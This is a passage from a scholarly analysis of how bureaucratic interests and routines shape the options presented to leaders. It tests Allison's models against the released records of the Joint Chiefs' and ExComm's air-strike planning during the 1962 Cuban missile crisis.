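Two attacks per bridge, or 40 in all, give about a 0.15 chance of success. Eighty attacks raise it to 0.85, and 120 to about 0.99. A planner ordered to make success nearly certain will therefore ask for three times as many attacks as one ordered to hit each bridge twice, whatever his service wants. The size of the request reveals less about service interests than who demanded near certainty and whether the same staff demanded it of the options it liked.

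Advisers can also choose which risks to stress. Gelb and Halperin described how the CIA presented the Bay of Pigs invasion in early 1961. Eisenhower had let the agency start training Cuban refugees for a landing, and it now needed approval from Kennedy, the skeptical new president. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and his assistant Richard Bissell emphasized the need for secrecy, which persuaded Kennedy to keep most of the experts in the State Department, and in the CIA itself, out of the discussions. They took their papers away after each briefing so that nobody could study them. When Kennedy worried about a complete failure, they assured him that the refugees could head for the nearby mountains and fight on as guerrillas. But fewer than a third had any guerrilla training, an almost impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains, and nobody had told the leaders of the invasion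 to go there.

Kennedy heard a lot about the danger of leaks but got little accurate information about the danger of defeat. Gelb and Halperin used the story to illustrate the rule that officials say what will convince, which implies that Dulles and Bissell knew that what they told him was wrong. But the facts they reported could also mean that the two men believed in the operation so strongly that they never checked the map. Either way, the excluded experts were the people most likely to have mentioned the swamp.

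When several services have to agree on a plan, the easiest one to agree on gives each of them something to do. Allison wrote that the Air Force's 1962 plan for an air strike on Cuba included the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo "in deference to the Navy". During the Vietnam War, planners divided North Vietnam into zones and gave most of them to either the Air Force or the Navy. Neither example is conclusive, because the artillery could have shelled the base in reply to an air strike, and separate zones help to keep Air Force and Navy aircraft out of each other's way.

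Requiring agreement can also make a list of options more conventional. The Heritage Foundation's *A Solid Case for Pentagon Reorganization*, an advocacy paper, criticized the Joint Chiefs for routinely seeking a consensus of the services, which it said handicapped them in giving the president objective and timely advice. If four officers must all accept an option, and each independently has a one in five chance of objecting to an unusual one, an unusual option survives with probability 0.8^4, or about 0.41. Although several staffs working separately are more likely to find an unusual option, the president is less likely to hear of it if several chiefs must agree.

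Finally, a staff can steer a leader toward the option it prefers by placing it between two extreme ones. Allison wrote in *Essence of Decision*, in a passage that Bendor and Hammond quote, that an organization may want to control choices more than to present them, and may therefore offer "one real alternative framed by two extremes". Henry Kissinger later joked in his memoirs that the classic list of this kind would be nuclear war, present policy or surrender. This works partly because people are drawn to the middle of a range, and partly because the leader appears to have had a choice.

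A padded list can be hard to recognize because its options easily pass the planners' test of being different from one another. The extremes ought to fail the test of acceptability, but a staff that wanted them on the list could grade them leniently. Better clues are whether anyone on the staff would have defended the extremes, and whether the staff worked them out in as much detail as the middle option. A cautious staff might also include extremes to show the leader the full range, which is reasonable if there is more than one real option between them.

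### Bargaining, and where the models overlap

Allison called the bargaining in Model III, the bureaucratic-politics account, a "central, competitive game". Each player has some independent power, because no president can personally decide everything. The players also think a wrong choice could be disastrous, so they fight for what they believe is right. Sometimes one group wins outright, but Allison thought the result was more often one that nobody had intended.

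Officials also deal with dozens of issues a day, taking each on whatever terms it comes up before hurrying to the next. What the government eventually does about any one issue combines one official's decision, a compromise over the wording of a cable, a bargain among cabinet members and a few things that somebody forgot or misunderstood. Halperin and colleagues describe decisions that look like an orchestrated attempt to influence another country but are shaky compromises between rivals in Washington. A set of options can come about in the same way. A leader may mistake the middle option for the staff's best judgment when it is a compromise between two services.

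Allison discussed padded lists under Model II rather than Model III, even though padding is a maneuver by people who want a certain outcome. In the same sentence he gave two reasons why lists are short. They are the effort of producing alternatives, which belongs with routines and limited search, and the organization's interest in controlling the choice, which he called more important. The Air Force's eight troubles also come under Model II. His account of routines therefore relied on interests from the beginning, and he separated the models less sharply than readers who take Model II to be about habit and Model III to be about motive.

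Bendor and Hammond analyzed the overlap between Models II and III by sorting models of policymaking according to four assumptions: how many decision-makers there are, whether they share goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Both models can fall into the same category, with many imperfectly rational actors who want different things and lack full information. Model II's actors at first seem imperfectly rational but able to share goals, yet Allison's remarks about organizational imperialism imply that their goals conflict. Model III's actors at first seem to be capable bargainers with conflicting goals, but his remarks about misperception and overloaded officials imply that they too are imperfectly rational.

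Allison and Halperin then combined the two in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972). In their footnotes, they cite Halperin's 1971 article "Why Bureaucrats Play Games" for organizational interests and Allison for routines and programs. They add that their discussion of organizational constraints draws heavily on Model II. In their account, officials bargain within limits set by the organizations' routines.

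The combined account seems right as a description of how governments work, but it makes missing options harder to explain. If a blockade isn't on the list, the

 staff may have had no plan for one, a reason to hide it, or both, and the account gives no basis for choosing among these answers. Bendor and Hammond thought the merger was probably a step in the wrong direction, because combining two theories before defining them clearly can easily produce inconsistent claims. It is better to treat routine and interest as rival explanations of each missing option, and to conclude that both apply only when there is evidence for each.

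They also doubted that bargaining explains the decision of October 1962. They found little sign in Allison's account that ExComm members had formed coalitions, traded favors or split the difference. If the blockade was a result nobody intended, Kennedy must have wanted something else, but Allison gave no evidence of that. These objections count against Model III as an account of the final choice, but less against bargaining over the list of options, because the services could have compromised before the options reached ExComm.

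### Whether officials stand where they sit

Model III is best known for Miles's law, a saying that Allison repeated: "where you stand depends on where you sit". If it is true, a diplomat should argue for talks, a general for force, and each service for the option that it would lead. This is the most testable claim in the account, and it has performed rather poorly in tests.

Krasner began with Allison's own case, the Cuban missile crisis. The Joint Chiefs favored force in October 1962, but McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, was among the more cautious members of ExComm. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who urged an air strike, held no office that would explain his view. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any department. On Vietnam, in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended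 the military. Krasner also noticed that Allison hedged, writing that position is enough for reliable predictions about an official's stand, but also that officials filter its effects through the "baggage" they bring to the job.

These examples show that the saying has exceptions, but Krasner chose them to make a point, and most of them are the president's own political appointees. Career officers are a fairer test because they owe their promotions to a service. Richard Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977, revised in 1991) compares the advice of senior officers and civilians on decisions about the use of force. Betts found that officers were generally no keener than civilian advisers to intervene, but were more inclined to escalate once American forces were fighting. Presidents were most likely to follow the officers' advice when it was against using force.

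Halperin's account of interests may fit this pattern quite well, though a simple picture of hawkish generals does not. A small intervention under tight political control threatens a service's autonomy, and a failure damages its morale and reputation, so its leaders have reasons to stay out. Once they are in, they have the same reasons to want more force and fewer restrictions. However, an officer who cared only about the country might give the same advice, on the grounds that half-measures tend to fail.

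*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Edward Rhodes, 1994) tests whether interests within the Navy explain its choices. The Navy should be an easy case for the theory, since its aviators, submariners and surface officers have separate careers and want different ships. The theory predicts that a chief of naval operations who came up as an aviator will tilt money and forces toward carriers. Rhodes found that the chief's background did not predict the Navy's choices in this way, and that ideas about what naval warfare would be like explained them better. One possible reply is that an aviator who becomes chief is now responsible for the whole Navy. That would be consistent with the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit, but it would also concede that twenty or thirty years in one community can matter less than the theory suggests.

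David Welch reached a similar conclusion in his 1992 review of research on Allison's two organizational models. He found that an official's position only weakly predicted what the official wanted, and that two decades of work had produced less than the models' popularity would suggest.

In the largest test, *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) proposed that advisers' positions affect what they know rather than what they want. Leaders lack the time to collect information themselves, so they rely on advisers, each of whom heads a specialized organization. Defense officials study an enemy's forces, which satellites and aircraft can often see. Diplomats study its politics, including how united the country is and how much its people will endure, which are usually harder to observe. Schub therefore expected diplomats to talk more about politics and sound less certain than defense officials.

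Schub studied 61 occasions from the Eisenhower through the Carter administrations when the president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. He collected memos to the president and transcripts of meetings the president attended, and divided them by speaker into 5,404 contributions from 176 people. He labeled 475 passages by hand as political or military and trained a program to classify the rest. The program was 88 percent accurate when checked against the hand-labeled passages. He measured uncertainty by counting words from a list of 96, such as "possibility" and "approximately". To measure hawkishness, he read the documents himself and judged whether State Department officials or Defense Department civilians wanted the more aggressive policy in each crisis.

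State Department officials talked more about politics. After North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane in 1969, their contributions scored 0.89 on a scale from purely military (0) to purely political (1), against an average of 0.35 for the Joint Chiefs and the rest of the Defense Department. Across all the crises, words from a list of terms expressing uncertainty made up 5.6 percent of what State Department officials said and 5.0 percent of what others said. The gap was small, but it widened when each side kept to its own specialty. Before the 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic, Defense officials were sure that it would take at most two divisions to stabilize the island, while a senior diplomat warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

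Whether officials worked at State or Defense did not predict who was more hawkish. The two departments took similar positions in nearly half of the cases. Defense civilians were more aggressive in 30 percent of the cases and State Department officials in 25 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some officials also changed sides. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved it, but three years later Rogers consented to B-52 raids on industrial sites around Hanoi and Haiphong, and Laird opposed them.

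This is good evidence against the idea that departments have fixed leanings toward peace or war, but it can't exclude a mild leaning. If all 61 cases count, the departments disagreed in only about 33, and a true split of 60 to 40 could easily look like the one Schub found. A more serious limit is that Schub left officers out of the comparison of policies, because combat experience and preferences about missions complicate their advice. Those mission preferences are the interests that Halperin described.

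Hawkishness is also a poor measure of such interests. An admiral who prefers a blockade to an air strike is taking the less hawkish position, but he may be defending his service. Schub examined what advisers told the president, but much of the work on an option set is done at lower levels, where he acknowledged that parochial interests might be stronger.

Even so, his results suggest how bureaucratic position could shape the set of options without anyone pursuing an interest. If a president hears mostly from the Defense Department, the options with precise estimates will be military ones. An option that depends on splitting an enemy's leadership will look vague by comparison, or nobody will write it up. The remedy is then to include diplomats in the discussions, whether or not the generals are selfish.

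### Conflicting goals and conflicting beliefs

Two advisers can share a goal and still fight bitterly over how to reach it. If the secretary of defense thinks bombing will make an enemy negotiate, and the secretary of state thinks it will make the enemy dig in, they disagree about cause and effect. Bendor and Hammond complained that Allison mentioned differing beliefs but didn't separate them properly from differing goals. They thought the arguments in ExComm could have come mainly from honest disagreement about what each option would do. The anger and persistence of those arguments don't rule this out, since people also argue fiercely about facts when the stakes are high.

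James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, two scholars of organizations, argued that people who agree about causes but want different things tend to bargain, while people who want the same thing but disagree about causes try to persuade each other. The way a dispute ends is therefore a clue to whether it was about goals or beliefs. If the Air Force drops its objection to a plan after seeing new photographs, the disagreement was probably about beliefs. If it drops the objection after getting a share of the mission, the disagreement was probably about goals, because a share of the mission doesn't make the plan any more likely to work. This clue is hard to use because people who have made a trade usually say they changed their minds because of the evidence.

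A staff's mistakes can also help show whether service interests shaped its estimates. If the estimates are honest guesses, some should err in the service's favor and some against it. If either direction were equally likely, ten wrong estimates in a row would all exaggerate the need for the service's own forces only about once in a thousand times. But such a run would not prove that anyone was protecting a budget, because officers who have all learned from the same books and wars will also make their mistakes in the same direction.

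The best evidence would come from cases in which the rewards change while the training stays the same. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 came close to this by making service in joint posts, outside an officer's own branch, a normal requirement for promotion to general or admiral. Officers who had spent their careers in bombers or on carriers now had a reason to please people from other services. If their advice changed within a year or two, interest must have strongly influenced it. If it changed only as younger officers with different training replaced them, belief is the better explanation.

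The comparison would be imperfect because the law also changed other things, including the power of the Joint Chiefs' chairman. The law didn't end the rivalry either. RAND researchers who studied the following three decades still described the services as having their own strategies for competing with one another. But the advice of officers who served both before and after the change would be much better evidence than another list of officials whose positions did or didn't match the interests of their organizations.

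## The air-strike options of October 1962

The Air Force's planned air strike on Cuba is Allison's main example of a service shaping an option. This example can be checked unusually well against later evidence, because Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings and the government has since released papers that Allison could not see in 1968.

### Allison's version

Allison wrote that most members of ExComm, including Kennedy, at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. They left the details to the Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro and was unhappy that Kennedy had held it back in 1961. Its officers thought their task was to get rid of a Communist Cuba. Their plan called for as many as 500 sorties (flights by one aircraft) and would have hit airfields and storage depots as well as missile sites.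 ExComm members repeatedly said that its size bewildered them.

In this account, the Air Force never studied the smaller, surgical strike in detail during the first week. Its planners ruled it out because they classed the medium-range missiles as "mobile" and thought only extensive bombing could be sure of destroying them. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days. Officials then relabeled the missiles "movable", worked out the surgical strike in detail, and added it to the options under consideration.

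By then Kennedy had chosen the blockade. He had asked about a surgical strike once more on Sunday, 21 October, and General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, had told him that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90 percent effectiveness. "That fact was false," Allison wrote. If he was right, the president lost an option he wanted because of a careless label and a plan made for another purpose.

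### The records released since

The newer records vary in quality. The best are the tapes, which preserve what people said, apart from some unclear passages. The Joint Chiefs also kept transcripts of their own meetings. Someone took handwritten notes from these in 1976, and Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, report that the transcripts were apparently destroyed afterward. The notes, typed up in 1993, are one person's selection, with some lines censored and others illegible, and nobody can check them against the originals. They are good evidence of what the Chiefs decided but weaker evidence of their exact words.

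The record of a Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) meeting supports Allison on the contingency plans. On 15 October, the day before Kennedy learned of the missiles, the Chiefs and McNamara went over two existing plans for attacking Cuba, according to *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 15*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. One plan called for an airborne assault after five days of preparation. The other needed 18 days, and McNamara objected that the enemy would use the time to prepare while pressure from other countries grew.

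Pilots had folders of maps and instructions for every known target in Cuba. McNamara said on 16 October that they had none for the missile launchers, which nobody had known about. So the armed forces were best prepared to bomb the targets Kennedy cared about least, the airfields and antiaircraft sites.

### Kennedy asks for a smaller strike

At the first White House meeting on 16 October, a civilian, McNamara, argued for a wide attack. According to the transcript from the JFK Library (1996), he proposed that any strike should hit the airfields, aircraft hidden elsewhere and possible nuclear storage sites as well as the missiles. He thought this would take several hundred sorties and might kill two or three thousand Cubans. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked whether he was "absolutely clear" that a strike had to be this wide. McNamara answered that Cuban fighters could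 fly in low over the water and bomb the American coast in revenge.

He may have been passing on what officers had told him. The Chiefs had met that morning and agreed to recommend surprise attacks on missiles, airfields, antiaircraft sites, patrol boats and tanks, along with preparations to invade. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, reported later in the day that McNamara agreed with all but one point of their recommendation, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. In the afternoon the Chiefs went further, saying they would advise Kennedy to do nothing if he decided to attack only the medium-range missiles.

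Taylor took this message to the White House that evening. He argued that a narrow strike would invite attacks on the United States by the aircraft it left intact, and that surprise would work only once. Kennedy disagreed. He thought hitting only the missiles would be much easier to defend politically, and he worried attacking airfields would start a larger fight and leave him with little argument against an invasion. "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one, General," he said. Bundy also liked the smaller strike because he thought it was a proportionate response.

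McNamara then conceded that the Pentagon had no plan limited to the missiles and nuclear storage sites. Since Kennedy had shown some interest, he said, "we ought to provide you that option", and he added that it would be easy. Evidently nobody had worked out the details of such a strike, since in the same meeting he had suggested that it would take "a relatively small number" of sorties, then several hundred, and then 50 to 100.

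Taylor did call the missiles mobile that evening, but in answer to a different proposal. Robert Kennedy had asked whether the president could announce the discovery, keep planes over the sites, and attack only if the Soviets began to move the missiles. Taylor said that crews would hide the missiles at any sign of an attack and could pull them under trees "almost at once". The CIA's deputy director, General Marshall Carter, had already described them as field missiles, designed for crews to set up and fire within six hours.

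So the label did not come only from the Air Force, and Taylor used it to argue against giving a warning. He objected to a small strike because it would leave Cuba's aircraft intact. In unrecorded meetings, Air Force planners may have used the label as Allison described. But the Chiefs' main argument for a wide attack would have been the same even if everyone at the White House had known that moving a missile took six days.

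### The five target lists

The Joint Staff, a group of officers from all the services who work for the Chiefs, spent that night estimating how many sorties each of five target lists would need. Their director reported the results on 17 October:

| List | Targets | Sorties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medium-range missiles and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
| II | List I, plus MiG fighters and IL-28 light bombers | 104 |
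| III | List II, plus other air forces, antiaircraft missiles, other surface-to-surface missiles and missile boats | 194 |
| IV | All significant military targets except tanks | 474 |
| V | List IV, plus tanks | 2,002 |

The narrow strike had no plan at first, but within one night it had a sortie estimate. The fifth list was meant to prepare for an invasion, so it included tanks, which alone added 1,528 sorties. Allison's figure of 500 is close to the total for the fourth list, which was nine times the size of the first.

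These were rough estimates, however, not a plan. When McNamara proposed the exercise, he said he did not think all the target lists were reasonable alternatives, but they would give Kennedy an order of magnitude. Allison's claim that nobody examined the surgical strike "in detail" during the first week could still be true of the military's work.

The estimates were also too low. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*, the planners had not explicitly counted escorts, attacks on air defenses, or flights to photograph the damage, and they had to raise the figures substantially several days later. "What! These figures were reported to the White House," Taylor said. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen." He seems to have meant that a sudden increase in the figures would weaken the case for any air strike, which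 the Chiefs wanted.

The mistaken initial estimate of 52 sorties counts against the view that the staff inflated the narrow strike to get it rejected. The error made the option that their superiors opposed look as if it needed fewer sorties than it did. An overnight rush explains the error better, though the later correction did work against the narrow strike.

The same notes contain the clearest sign of an organizational interest. The Chiefs wanted their opposition to a missiles-only strike on record because "if things went wrong, they might get the blame." This concern was about the reputation of the Chiefs and their services and had little to do with budgets or missions. Their military argument may still have been sincere, since officers who expected a strike to fail would also have wanted that on record.

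People outside the services also favored a wide attack. On 17 October McCone (1962), who as director of the CIA had no bomber force to protect, proposed giving Castro and the Soviets 24 hours to start dismantling their weapons. If they did not, he wanted a massive surprise strike on the airfields, the medium-range missiles and the antiaircraft sites.

### The narrow strike on paper

The Office of the Historian's *Standing Committee Paper, undated*, from the files of Kennedy's special counsel, Theodore Sorensen, spends ten pages on the small strike, a single attack of 50 sorties on the known medium-range missile sites. It argues that the world would see the attack as proportionate and that the attack could be over within an hour, before anyone had time to react. It adds that Khrushchev might even treat the strike as no more important than his own shooting down of an American U-2 in 1960.

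They acknowledged that the attack would miss any missiles that the photographs had not revealed and would leave Castro able to strike Miami or Cape Canaveral, though they argued that he was unlikely to risk almost certain destruction. They also compared attacking without notice with giving Khrushchev and Castro 24 hours' warning, and outlined messages to both men. The diplomatic side of the option was therefore well developed, but the military plan still consisted of little more than a number of sorties and a type of target.

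Support for striking only the missile sites weakened on 18 October. New photographs showed permanent sites for longer-range missiles, which convinced Taylor, who had until then opposed an invasion, that air strikes would not be enough and that the United States would have to occupy Cuba. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 18*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had already rejected a plan to tell some allies on Tuesday, hit only the missile sites on Wednesday, and then wait. Taylor told the Chiefs that he had asked Kennedy whether they "could discard the partial air strike", and that the meeting had settled on the third, fourth or fifth target list.

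This was an open attempt to shorten the president's list. The chairman told Kennedy what he wanted to remove, and Kennedy could refuse.

By 20 October the advocates of an air strike had come to agree with the Chiefs. The Office of the Historian's *Paper, October 20* proposes a surprise attack on the missiles, antiaircraft sites, high-performance aircraft and nuclear storage. According to the paper, a strike limited to known missile sites was "no longer recommended even by those who first proposed it", because Cuba would still have a substantial air force. It argues that the United States should attack the whole buildup at once or not at all.

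Kennedy brought the option back that afternoon. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), he said that the Soviet planes in Cuba did not particularly concern him and that the country could live with the bombers. He thought the missiles had an entirely different effect on opinion in Latin America. Taylor again asked him to include the fighters and bombers, but Kennedy directed that the plans cover only missiles and missile sites, and that the preparations be complete in three days.

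On the evening of October 20, Taylor relayed an order to the Chiefs to be ready for a strike "against missiles only", either without warning on Monday or Tuesday or after 24 hours' notice, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. He also told them that the president had decided on a blockade, and said that "this was not one of our better days".

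Kennedy chose the blockade at the same meeting at which he ordered plans for a surgical strike. This counts against Allison's argument that he was forced into the blockade because he believed he had no such strike to order. Kennedy did have reason to doubt that a surgical strike would work, because McNamara had told the meeting that even the Chiefs' 800-sortie plan would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best.

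### General Sweeney's arithmetic

Sweeney presented his plan to Kennedy late the next morning. McNamara, Taylor and Robert Kennedy were there, and McCone joined later. The fullest account of the meeting is Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). American intelligence now believed that Cuba had equipment for about 40 launchers. It had located 36 of them, and 32 had enough equipment in place to be worth attacking.

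Sweeney would deal with the defenses by sending about eight aircraft against each of five antiaircraft missile sites, and twelve to cover each of three airfields with MiG fighters:

(5 × 8) + (3 × 12) = 76

Replacement aircraft brought this to about 100 sorties. Six aircraft would then attack each of the 32 to 36 launchers, or 192 to 216 in all, but according to the notes the Air Force would fly "a total of approximately 250 sorties" for this purpose. Adding attacks on the MiGs and the IL-28 bombers would raise the total to 500.

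It isn't clear whether the 250 sorties include the 100 against the defenses. If they don't, the missile strike would take about 350 sorties, and the flights above 216 could be replacements. If the 250 do include them, only 150 are left for the launchers, or four to five each, and the plan called for six.

Yet Taylor told the Chiefs soon afterward that Sweeney needed "an additional 150 planes to get the missiles" and 500 for the whole job, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Some planes might have flown twice, which would reconcile 150 planes with about 200 sorties. Or someone may have mixed up the figures, since 150 is also the difference between 350 and 500. The strike on the missiles and their defenses probably needed between 250 and 350 sorties.

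This is five to seven times the 52 sorties of 17 October, but most of the growth has an ordinary explanation. McNamara had counted 16 launchers on 16 October, so 52 sorties meant about three per launcher, ignoring the storage sites. At the same rate, 36 launchers would need 108 sorties. Sweeney doubled the rate to six, which raised the number to 216, and added 100 for the defenses that the Joint Staff had left out, for a total of 316.

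Only the doubled rate looks like padding, and it is easy to defend. If six aircraft leave a launcher a 0.1 chance of surviving, and each aircraft hits or misses independently, three aircraft would leave it a chance of √0.1, or about 0.32. About 11 of 36 launchers would then survive the smaller attack, and about four would survive the larger one. If each survivor might fire a nuclear missile at an American city, a planner would have reason to ask for the extra aircraft even without a service interest.

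Sweeney strongly recommended destroying the MiGs and the bombers as well, and this time Kennedy gave way, dropping his missiles-only order within a day of giving it. According to the notes, he agreed that a strike should "probably" include them. In Taylor's version, he said that "if we make the strike we will do the whole job". A third record, McCone's (1962) *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, describes a decision that even the smallest strike must cover the missile sites, the airfields and any necessary antiaircraft sites.

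### What 90 percent meant

Taylor told Kennedy at the same meeting that "the best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles." Allison attributed the figure to Sweeney and left out the word "known", as did *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a later military study. But the omission changes the meaning a great deal. The Americans assumed that about 48 missiles were in Cuba and had located about 30. According to the notes of the meeting, the known missiles were probably no more than 60 percent of the total. Destroying 90 percent of these would mean destroying

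0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

or about 54 percent of all the missiles. Of 48 missiles, about 22 would be left.

McCone gave the figure yet another meaning in his memorandum, writing that McNamara and Taylor could not be sure of destroying every missile and "indicated a 90 per cent probability", which suggests a nine in ten chance of destroying them all. If instead each of 30 known missiles independently had a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all of them would be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. Two people at the same meeting could therefore have left with very different ideas of the risk.

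Allison called the 90 percent claim false because nobody had carefully studied the surgical strike and because the missiles were hard to move. Even if he was right and pilots could have destroyed every missile they knew about, they would have destroyed only 60 percent of the total, compared with 54 percent under the 90 percent claim. The larger problem was that the Americans had not found the other 40 percent.

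A defender of Allison could reply that, because the missiles took six days to move, Kennedy could have waited for another photograph and had more time to find the others before striking. This is a reasonable point, although the Soviets were getting more missiles ready with each week of delay.

The 54 percent figure also understates how effective the strike would have been in one respect, because a missile can't fire without a launcher. The Americans had located 36 of the 40 launchers, and some of the missing missiles were probably reloads. If the 90 percent applied to launchers too, an attack on all 36 would have destroyed about 32 and left about eight of the 40. The CIA estimated that only eight to twelve missiles were operational that day.

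But the attackers could not all arrive at once. The first wave would give the Soviets about 10 minutes' warning and the second about 40, while the final countdown took 20 to 40 minutes. A crew that had already prepared its missile for the countdown might be able to fire before the second wave arrived. So Kennedy had good reasons to doubt a surgical strike, whether or not the missiles were really "mobile."

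### Work on the strike after the blockade began

Civilians returned to the idea of a narrower strike in the second week, as Allison reported. The Office of the Historian's *Paper prepared by Dillon's group, October 25* (1962), by officials working with Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, describes an attack on only the missile bases and bombers. Leaflets would warn people near the targets to leave. American aircraft would hit the antiaircraft sites and airfields only if the planes sent to photograph the results came under attack.

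The plan supports Allison's chronology better than his explanation. The group didn't mention how long the missiles took to move, and its list of disadvantages still included the risk that the strike would miss some weapons and lead to further attacks or an invasion. The group also kept the bombers on the target list, though Kennedy had not wanted them there on 20 October.

Meanwhile, the military option kept growing. On 27 October, according to a recollection in Time, the Joint Chiefs recommended attacking within 36 hours, with 1,080 sorties on the first day, followed by an invasion.

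### Missing, expensive or rejected

The missiles-only strike was missing from the military's plans for about a day, but the Chiefs had not overlooked it. They discussed it on the afternoon of 16 October and decided that they would rather do nothing, so they had already rejected it by the time McNamara offered to have it planned. The omission could be mistaken for the result of a habit of narrow search, because the strike used existing forces and the staff worked out overnight what it would require once the president showed interest.

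Routine had more influence on what was ready. The target folders covered airfields and antiaircraft sites, and the contingency plans were for large operations. If a crisis had left only hours to decide, Kennedy might have had nothing smaller to order. But he had days, and the staff needed only a night to estimate what a smaller strike would require and less than a week to give him a plan for hitting the missiles and their defenses. The evidence supports a fairly weak version of the claim that an organization's repertoire limits its leaders.

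The open search was also wider than the five lists suggest. On 16 October Bundy, a civilian, proposed dropping a battalion of paratroopers after the air strike to make sure of the missiles. The services had not offered this option, and he did not think the Army or the Chiefs would normally consider it. He admitted that getting the battalion out again would be "a hell of a problem". Other civilians rejected the idea a minute later. McNamara thought the risk was too great, and Bundy conceded that it was probably a bad idea.

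The strike came to require a lot of resources, mainly because the target list was long. From the first day, the Chiefs pressed to include the aircraft in Cuba, arguing that any left intact could be used for reprisals. McNamara, McCone and eventually the advisers who had proposed a narrow strike accepted this argument. Kennedy resisted for five days before agreeing. The records don't establish whether he was convinced or had tired of opposing advisers who all depended on the same military estimates.

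A smaller and more certain strike would still have faced objections. Robert Kennedy told the 21 October meeting that a strike would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack", and that the Soviet response could lead to general nuclear war. The first objection applies to a surprise attack of any size, and Allison named this moral argument as one of the two reasons for choosing the blockade. President Kennedy might well have made the same choice even if Sweeney had promised him that a strike would destroy every missile.

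The services' positions only partly support an explanation based on their interests. On the morning of 16 October the Army's chief wanted an air attack followed by an invasion, while the Air Force's representative thought that efficient air strikes and a naval blockade might make an invasion unnecessary. Each officer favored a course that gave his own service a leading part. But the commandant of the Marines, whose troops would have led the landing, preferred to begin with an ultimatum.

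Admiral Anderson is the clearest exception to the theory that each service promotes the option it would lead. The Navy would run a blockade, and on 20 October McNamara put him in charge of the team preparing the case for one. Anderson protested that it would be like locking the barn door after someone had stolen the horse. He thought a blockade would fail to remove the missiles and would bring a confrontation with the Soviet Union when the quarrel should be with Cuba. He had also recommended invading Cuba as the only way to remove its Communist government, so his beliefs about the goal probably mattered more than the Navy's role.

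### How far to trust Allison's evidence

Zelikow had helped to transcribe Kennedy's recordings before he and Allison revised *Essence of Decision* in 1999, and the new edition used them. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Stanford historian Barton Bernstein (2000) acknowledged the book's influence but argued that the revised edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

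Better documents might not settle which model explains the Chiefs' preference for a wide air attack. That preference fits Model I because surviving aircraft could have bombed Florida, Model II because pilots already had target folders for the airfields, and Model III because the Chiefs feared being blamed if a small strike failed. An analyst who doesn't say beforehand what would count against each model can find support for all three in the same week of meetings.

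Allison claimed that the Navy never moved its blockade line closer to Cuba, despite Kennedy's order to do so. He based this on where the Navy boarded the freighter *Marcula*, roughly 400 nautical miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. The Navy had been trailing the ship for more than nine hours, and at 10 to 20 knots it would have covered between 90 and 190 nautical miles, so a first contact near the original 500-mile line is plausible. But a destroyer can leave its station to meet a ship, and one boarding can't establish where the whole line was. Allison then inferred that the Navy's resistance had forced Kennedy to let one or more Soviet ships through. Even if the line stayed where it was, Kennedy may have let ships pass to give Khrushchev more time, or may never have pressed the order. Ship positions don't show which explanation is right. The Navy's orders and the destroyers' logs would be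 much better evidence.

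## When leaders get options their organizations did not offer

In October 1962 Kennedy asked for a smaller air strike than the Joint Chiefs wanted, and the Joint Staff had a rough estimate the next day. Some of Allison's critics think that any president can get an option by asking for it, and that when one is missing, it is usually because the president isn't interested enough to ask.

### The case for presidential control

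Krasner pointed out that the president appoints and can dismiss department heads, who tend to share his values. The president also decides who gets to talk to him, and he can support an agency's budget or give its work to someone else. An agency that wants to protect its interests therefore has good reason to please him.

According to Krasner, a president who pays attention can also compel the bureaucracy to produce alternatives. He can set up a staff whose only interest is keeping his confidence, as Nixon did under his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. He can ask several agencies for proposals, or draw on his own knowledge of history. He can also break programs into their separate procedures and recombine them, which would make a short repertoire much less confining. This all takes time, but Krasner thought how presidents spend their time reflects what they value.

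Krasner also worried that blaming the bureaucracy would excuse elected leaders too easily, since voters can't sensibly punish a president for something he didn't control. His worry is a reason to hope presidents have control, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Robert Art made a similar case in 1973. *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* (Hoyt, 2000) summarizes him as arguing that presidents choose advisers who think as they do, so the advisers seldom press ideas that the president dislikes. This similarity may be a disadvantage when an option is missing, because the advisers may overlook the same things as the president.

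*The Nixon-Kissinger Foreign Policy System and U.S.-European Relations* (Kohl, 1975) suggests that presidential control varies a lot within one administration. Kohl, who had served on the National Security Council staff, concluded that no single model explained Nixon's foreign policy. He classed relations with Moscow and the economic measures of August 1971 as "royal-court" decisions, made by a ruler and a few trusted aides. Arms control, the Berlin negotiations and American troop levels in Europe followed a mixture of patterns. Bureaucratic factors alone explained international economic policy in the autumn of 1971.

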